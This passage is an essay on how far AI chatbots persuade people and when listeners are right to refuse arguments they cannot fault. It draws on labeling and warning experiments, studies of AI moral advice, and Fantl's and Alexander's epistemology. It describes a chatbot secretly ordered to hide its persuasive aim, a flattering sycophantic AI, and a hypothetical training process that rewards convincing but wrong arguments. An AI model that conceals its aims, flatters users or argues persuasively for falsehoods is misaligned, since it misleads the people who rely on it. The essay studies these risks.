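If people accepted these arguments because they saw AI as a neutral expert, telling them that the speaker is human should change the results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The differences between the labels were about a point or less and could be due to chance. In their conversations, Boissin and colleagues described GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an expert. They also found no difference, even after allowing for the 21% of the expert group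 who suspected that they were talking to an AI.

The evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which people judged an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as AI-written. But people can rate a message as unpersuasive and still change their minds, and Gallegos and her co-authors point out that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably match the messages' effects. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, also conclude that chatbots succeed on health topics despite being perceived as AI.

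AI labels may do so little because people already know they are talking to an AI. In an experiment reported in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 UK adults on one of 60 policy issues. It moved them by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everybody in both groups knew that they were talking to an AI. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before a rule in the European Union's AI Act began to require chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

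A third group saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the people who had seen no label. People evidently treat a speaker as a suspect source when they learn it has a concealed aim, but not merely because it is artificial. The design can't show whether the aim, the method or the concealment mattered most.

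Less specific warnings have had less effect. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot was promoting it, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search page. One group was explicitly warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them, but this did not appear to be enough to make people notice the persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people were given different warnings about a sycophantic AI, one that flatters its users and agrees with them. The warnings lowered trust in the AI a little but did not change its influence.

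When a warning does work, it can also keep people from accepting the truth. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, chosen because they held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. A version of ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some people read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Those given the strongest warning also saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

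The strong warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among people who firmly held the mistaken belief, 22% of those who saw the strong warning reversed their view completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. People who saw the strong warning also wrote and argued more. In the experiments with demonstrative arguments, by contrast, distrust seemed to make people pay less attention. The difference may be because people solving a logic puzzle have no party to defend.

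Warnings made both chatbots less persuasive, the one campaigning for assorted policies and the one correcting mistakes. Neither experiment compared true conclusions with false ones, so neither shows whether the warned listeners had become better judges or were just harder to persuade.

Labels changed little in the experiments that tested them, so we can conclude that people respond more to what a chatbot writes than to what it is. But in the experiments on conspiracy theories, they responded about equally to good and bad arguments, so their attention to content is not reassuring. The source did matter to some people. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model pushed them, and that people who used AI often moved less.

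### From these chatbots to a far better arguer

The reduction claim begins with an arguer who could convince you of anything, and none of these chatbots comes close. The largest average shift in the conspiracy experiments was 25 points out of 100. In the 2026 experiments, about half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. The researchers had also chosen favourable conditions. The participants in the conspiracy experiments were unsure to begin with, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

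Much of the effect also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was still detectable. However, a single conversation is a poor model of daily use of the same chatbot.

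The trend in the 2025 experiments is a bad guide to how persuasive a far more capable model would be. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, so if the trend continued, a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the main training run, so size is not what matters most. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and no experiment has come close enough to such a limit to reveal it.

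The comparison with the debaters suggests a further reason for caution. At the same length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than well-prepared humans. Its advantage came from writing more, faster, rather than from finding better arguments or hiding the flaws in bad ones more skilfully. No participant has faced a far superior arguer, who might need only three sentences, so the results don't show how listeners would fare against one.

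These experiments do suggest that the likelihood ratio can approach 1 even when the arguer is far less skilled than that. GPT-4o moved people by only about 12 points, but it moved them as far towards false theories as away from them. It was enough that the listeners couldn't check the premises. The experiments don't show whether a chatbot could do the same when listeners can check everything, because none of them gave it a short problem like the Linda puzzle and told it to defend the wrong answer.

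## Arguments a listener can neither fault nor check

When he was young, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites the history of the ancient world. It seemed so obviously right that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals he found were so devastating that he was amazed he had ever believed Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to them, which won him back, and he went back and forth several more times.

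In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains how he stopped being swayed by Velikovsky's theories. Reading other crackpots helped him more than the consensus view did. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or the waves from a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now shows him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He thinks the rules of probability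 require this, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true.

Someone who doubts the explanation of the Linda puzzle can go through the two cases again, and someone who doubts a car dealer can ask for the inspection report. Alexander could follow Velikovsky's argument and find nothing wrong with it, but he had no comparable way to check it. He was in the position the reduction claim describes, although Velikovsky was only a talented human writer.

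### Evidence about one's own judgement

Alexander found four rival accounts of the Flood convincing. At most one of them can be right, so he could tell that at least three false theories had convinced him, even without knowing which account was true. The number of theories he had read also matters. If he had read forty and found only four convincing, he would have been convinced by about one false theory in ten, and his judgement would have been fairly good.

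Philosophers call this kind of discovery higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well your judgement is working rather than about the subject. Klement's mathematician gets such evidence when he learns that he was exhausted while checking his proof, because his tiredness has no bearing on the theorem. Alexander likewise learned nothing about the Bronze Age from his discovery.

Higher-order evidence of this sort weakens every conclusion that depends on the judgement in question. Alexander couldn't cite his own gullibility to dismiss Velikovsky and then accept the rebuttals because he found them convincing. He needed a reason to prefer the historians that didn't depend on his ability to judge arguments about the ancient Near East, so he went back to relying on testimony and trusted them because they were professors.

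### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake

Schoolchildren sometimes meet this proof that 1 equals 0:

1. Let *a* and *b* both be 1, so that *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*, which gives *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtract *b*² from both sides, which gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factorise both sides, which gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Divide both sides by (*a* − *b*), which gives *a* + *b* = *b*.
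6. Subtract *b* from both sides, which gives *a* = 0. Since *a* is 1, 1 = 0.

Step 5 is the mistake, because it divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. But a child who doesn't spot this still knows that 1 is not 0, and so knows there is a mistake somewhere.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that the same can be true of controversial subjects, such as global warming, vaccination, who shot President Kennedy, and whether God exists. He calls you open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident in your own view when you have spent time with the argument, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Sometimes, he thinks, you shouldn't be open-minded in this sense. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises his reasoning in three steps:

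1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you have met an argument against it in which you can find no flaw.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

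If you know that a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, so you should disregard the argument. This reasoning seems to let you ignore all evidence against anything you know, and philosophers have treated that result as a paradox since Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman made it famous. Fantl accepts the result, but only when you still know the conclusion is false after hearing the argument, and he thinks that sometimes you don't. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he agrees that if many historians testified on television that George Washington was not the first US president, you would no longer know that he was, and you couldn't ignore them.

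### Why it can help to be an amateur

Fantl's first step is the hardest to accept, and he supports it by considering how surprised a listener should be when she can't find a flaw in an argument. Someone who knows little statistics should expect misleading statistical arguments to seem flawless to her, so she learns little when one does. An expert would usually spot the mistake, so her failure to find one is much stronger evidence that the argument is sound.

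Suppose, with invented figures, that a layperson and an expert are both 95% sure of something, and both read an argument against it. If they are wrong, each has a 95% chance of finding the argument flawless. If they are right, the argument is misleading, but the layperson still has an 80% chance of finding it flawless, while the expert has only a 10% chance. If both find it flawless, the layperson's confidence should fall from 95% to 94%, and the expert's to 67%.

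The calculation supports most of what Fantl says. He thinks that someone who still knows she is right shouldn't lower her confidence at all, but in the calculation the layperson's confidence falls by about one point. That hardly matters for a single argument, but it will matter for someone who meets a hundred.

Fantl applies the idea to psychic powers. Researchers who believe in them can point to analyses that combine many controlled studies. A sceptical reader may find that the obvious objections to these analyses fail and that she can't follow the subtler ones. Fantl thinks she can still know that psychic powers don't exist, because this seems obvious to her, and that impression may reflect a lifetime of experience in which nobody read minds.

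He also suggests a way to overcome this kind of resistance. An author who presents the opposing case fully teaches her readers how to judge arguments on the subject. If they still can't find a flaw in her own argument, they can no longer blame their ignorance. A suspect source with a good argument could do the same by first teaching the listener how arguments of that kind usually go wrong and letting her check this elsewhere.

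### Whether amateurs can rely on what seems obvious

One of the objections the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne raised in a 2024 symposium on the book is that an amateur should ask herself what an expert would do in her place. An expert who found the argument flawless would become less confident, so the amateur should too. Fantl replies that the amateur could equally say that the argument naturally looks good to her, since she doesn't really understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. But he accepts that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert couldn't find it either. With the figures above, learning this should lower her confidence to about 67% as well.

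The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a similar case absurd. A novice and an expert both know something, and neither can fault an argument against it. The expert then loses her knowledge, while the novice, who can see this happen, keeps hers. Fantl's concession deals with the novice who is watching. If the novice knows nothing about the expert, the difference between them seems reasonable, because only the expert has evidence that someone who usually spots such mistakes didn't spot one.

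Ballantyne also doubts that an amateur can rely on what feels obvious to her, because her sense of the obvious hasn't been trained on a representative sample of the facts. Fantl answers that people don't need to be experts in ethics to know that some acts are horribly wrong. They also have other support for their beliefs. Laypeople know, for example, that the Earth revolves around the sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green.

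Those last two examples are awkward for him, because most people believe them on the word of experts. The reviewer makes a similar criticism using the philosopher Graham Priest, who argues that some contradictions are true. A reader who can't fault Priest's argument can still know that he is wrong, but the reviewer thinks this is because she has good reason to believe that most logicians aren't persuaded. If she knew nothing about what logicians think, and had only her feeling that contradictions obviously can't be true, the reviewer thinks the reader would no longer know that Priest is wrong. Her inexperience also gives her a reason to doubt her own view, because if misleading arguments against it would easily fool her, misleading arguments for it may have fooled her already.

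Fantl replies to this last point that people can be amateurs about the argument without being amateurs about the basis of their belief. That is plainly right about the child and the proof, since she may be bad at algebra but knows that 1 is not 0 because she can count. Someone who accepts climate change because climatologists do is also fairly safe from a clever argument about tree rings, since she never relied on her own ability to judge such arguments. But if one compelling essay about tree rings convinced her and another now makes her doubt it, she can't keep her belief by saying she isn't competent to judge the second essay. The reviewer thinks that somebody who understands only part of the evidence, and doesn't know what experts think of the rest, should suspend judgement.

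### Listeners who only think they know

A conspiracy theorist also believes that she knows the truth, and would happily follow advice to disregard arguments against it. The reviewer calls the result "ostrich epistemology", in which people acquire knowledge and then hide from opposing arguments to protect it. The viewer who would lose her knowledge about Washington if she heard the historians could keep it by changing the channel before they spoke.

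Fantl compares his principle to the rule that it is safe to pull the trigger if the gun is empty. The rule is true, but someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may still kill a person by trying to follow it. He concedes that he says little in the book about how to tell whether you know something, so it isn't a complete guide. The comparison is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help someone who is listening to a skilled manipulator and wants to find out whether she knows what she thinks she knows. If the manipulator has been talking to her for months, he may have produced both her convictions and her sense that they are obvious.

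Closed-minded listeners can still have conversations. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024) imagines a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and starts repeating the claims of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. She wouldn't be open to adopting his beliefs, but she would try to understand what drew him to them, much as she might help someone with an irrational fear. She thinks she could do this without always stating her own opinion, and that holding it back needn't be deception.

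Fantl thinks such conversations often can't be both honest and effective. The friend wants her to discuss his evidence point by point. If he knew that she only wanted to change his mind and didn't intend to learn from him, he would be less willing to change it, and Fantl thinks that would be rational. She hides her motive for that reason. Fantl compares her to an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers of a house are avowed Nazis. He agrees with McCormick that some people can be both honest and effective, but thinks it takes unusual charm.

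To the friend, McCormick is a suspect source, though she is right about QAnon. Listeners seem to care about hidden motives, since the chatbot lost about half its persuasive effect when people could read its secret instructions.

### Asking a chatbot what is right

A listener who can't fault an argument about history can at least rely on historians. Moral questions are harder, because people disagree about who the experts are, and few of the answers can be tested. Many people now ask chatbots moral questions, so it matters whether people weigh the chatbots' reasons or simply follow their advice.

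Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, and that the advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody sacrifices one. The study had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the German research institute bidt. The science news site Scimex, in *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, reports that 80% said the advice hadn't affected their answers, but the answers they thought they would have given without it still tended to agree with whichever advice they had read.

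The three researchers then tested whether the reasons made any difference. They reported the results first in a preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and then in a paper, *Justification optional*. They gave 1,269 people advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an argument for it, and attributed the advice to either a chatbot or a human moral adviser. People accepted the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whichever adviser they thought it came from. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

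*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses dilemmas closer to everyday life. In one, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read unselfish advice. Who they thought had written the advice made no significant difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

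In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version about 70 points lower than the good one on a 100-point scale. Then both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma the participants had already answered. People changed their answers by 18.5 points on average, and the useless chatbot influenced them as much as the good one.

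In the third study, the chatbot backed its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons, or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. So the earlier results may not show that people ignored the source and judged the reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot one answer at a time, accepting anything that seems good enough.

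In a dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the influence of human and AI moral advisers in four studies, and suggests that people take an AI's advice to save themselves effort. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice didn't affect every decision, and it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who feared being wrong were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference.

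All this looks like the reduction claim in practice, because the argument moved people no further than the bare recommendation did. Another possible explanation is that people who saw only a recommendation supplied the reasons themselves, since everyone already knows why it might be right to keep a promise to an uncle, or tempting to take the extra $100. The chatbot's four sentences may then have added nothing new. In the experiment with deceptive explanations of news headlines, where people often couldn't have supplied the reasons, adding an argument did make the verdict more persuasive.

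But the weight people gave the recommendation itself is hard to justify. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which researchers reworded dilemmas without changing their logic. Language models favoured doing nothing over acting, and their answers changed depending on whether the same choice counted as "yes" or "no". People's answers stayed fairly stable. A recommendation that depends on how the user phrased the question is very weak evidence about what she ought to do, so she would do better to ignore it and consider the reasons.

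### A well-meaning adviser that is wrong

Nobody designed those models to mislead people about dilemmas. An AI with good intentions could still argue persuasively for a mistaken moral theory, and a listener who had concluded that it was honest would be less likely to resist the argument.

Ordinary training could produce an adviser whose arguments listeners can neither fault nor check. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at philosophy, so it asks professional philosophers to grade the model's arguments and rewards those they find flawless. For each question, the model writes nine wrong arguments and one right one. The philosophers find 20% of the wrong arguments flawless, compared with 80% of the right ones. On average, 1.8 wrong arguments and 0.8 right ones are rewarded per question, so about 69% of the rewards go to wrong arguments. The model learns to write arguments that philosophers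 can't fault, and many of those are wrong.

The company might try to correct this by penalising the model whenever judges praise an argument that someone can prove wrong. That could work in mathematics, but ethics has few proofs, so the model might learn to be careful about equations while staying as persuasive as ever about duties to future generations.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful. It adds that if such systems became common, people would have less reason to hold any belief they had formed through argument. Philosophers call this kind of reason for doubt an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false, as when you learn that a wall that looks red is lit by a red light.

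Experts have the most to lose from arguments they can neither fault nor check. When an argument convinces a good chemist about chemistry, that is decent evidence that the argument is right, and chemistry advances partly because chemists act on such evidence. Alexander can't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he loses little by ignoring them. If AI systems could convince chemists of false claims as easily as true ones, chemists would have to do the same in their own field, and would rarely change their minds.

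This would matter even if only some of the arguments they met were of this kind. Suppose an expert usually hears from ordinary arguers who can convince her with one bad argument in ten, so that being convinced raises her probability that a claim is true from 50% to 81%, as before. If one argument in five now comes from a system that can convince her of anything, and she can't tell which, being convinced raises it to only 71%.

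The decline of human experts would matter even if an AI that could persuade them of anything knew more than they did. The AI might still argue for claims it didn't know to be true. People would also need a way to find out whether an AI was an expert or merely sounded like one, and at present they mostly rely on human experts for that.

### What refusing costs

Refusing to listen can work well when most of the compelling arguments a person meets are wrong. Suppose somebody meets 100 compelling arguments against things she believes, and only 10 of them are right. If she accepts them all, she corrects 10 false beliefs but gives up 90 true ones. If she refuses them all, she keeps the 90 true beliefs along with the 10 false ones.

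She could ask a competent friend to check each argument. If he rejects 80% of the wrong arguments and 10% of the right ones, he will approve 18 wrong ones and 9 right ones. Accepting those would leave her with 19 false beliefs, more than if she refused every argument. But if a second friend, equally good and likely to make different mistakes, checks the arguments the first one approved, she ends up with between 5 and 6. Checking is better than refusing only if it is accurate enough to make up for how many of the arguments are wrong.

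Alexander thinks that responsible doctors behave in roughly this way. He once heard somebody complain both that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors wait for more studies, and then for meta-analyses that combine them, because a single plausible paper is weak evidence. He contrasts them with terrorists, many of whom, he says, are well-educated engineers. He speculates that a clever engineer has never had a bad experience with an argument he couldn't refute, so when he meets a good argument for terrorism, he acts on it.

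Refusing to be persuaded can also save people from respectable but mistaken views. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States and had found that nearly everybody involved had very convincing arguments for it. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent when the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. The student considered Butler, a conservative Catholic, wrong about almost everything else. Butler gave no reasons for his dissent, and the student wondered whether he had just been lucky.

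A habit of rejecting strange conclusions protects whatever people already believe, right or wrong. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. The claim that slavery was wrong would have sounded weird to many people who grew up among slaveholders, and a slaveholder who never let an argument change his mind would have kept his slaves. So Alexander is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false.

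The number of false beliefs doesn't show this, because it counts all 100 beliefs equally, even though being wrong about slavery is much worse than being wrong about the Early Bronze Age.

### Between accepting and refusing

The listener could change her mind a little after each argument, as the calculation for the layperson implies she should, but this is dangerous with a speaker who never runs out of arguments. Suppose she gives a conclusion a 1% chance of being true, and lets each argument for it multiply the odds by 1.1. After one argument she is at 1.1%, after 50 she is at 54%, and after 100 she is above 99%. She is wrong to treat every argument as fresh evidence, because she has known since the first few that this speaker can always find another one she can't fault. Since each further argument adds almost no evidence, she should make one small adjustment for the whole conversation.

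The listener could suspend judgement, as the reviewer of Fantl's book recommends for people who can't assess much of the evidence. But then a speaker could destroy her knowledge without convincing her of anything, just by giving her arguments she can't answer. That would be enough for a cigarette company, which only needs smokers to be unsure whether cigarettes are dangerous. Suspending judgement makes more sense when her original belief rested on the same kind of argument as the new one.

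Waiting has similar limits, but it does little harm when no decision is urgent, and other people may find any mistake in the meantime. The persuasive effect may also fade, as most of it did within months in the British experiments on AI persuasion. Good arguments would lose their effect too, unless the listener wrote them down and went back to them.

It also helps to separate taking an argument seriously from acting on it. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent answer to the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, and has never met anybody who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. A listener could similarly treat an AI's unfamiliar moral theory as a real possibility and still refuse to do anything irreversible because of it. She might try its advice on a small matter, such as how to divide the housework, and see whether she regrets the result.

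Or she could use the argument to start her own inquiry. Ballantyne proposed in the symposium that an open mind is mainly a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl objected that a scholar could spend his life studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without ever suspecting that they might be right. He adds that someone who will consider changing her mind depending on the details is already open-minded in his sense, just as a man who would rob a bank depending on the number of customers is willing to rob a bank. Even so, thinking about an argument can be useful to a listener who hasn't decided how much it should change her view. She can look for its premises in other sources and find out what its critics say, though an adviser who chose the topic has still influenced how she spends her time.

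More reading may not be enough. Alexander read several rounds of rebuttals but made progress only when he compared theories that couldn't all be true. A listener can do the same deliberately. If an AI has convinced her that she has no duties to future generations, she can ask for the best case that her duties to them outweigh all others. If she finds that equally convincing, at least one of the arguments is wrong, and she should give little weight to having been convinced by either. She should get the second case from somebody who believes it, since the same AI might write a weak one.
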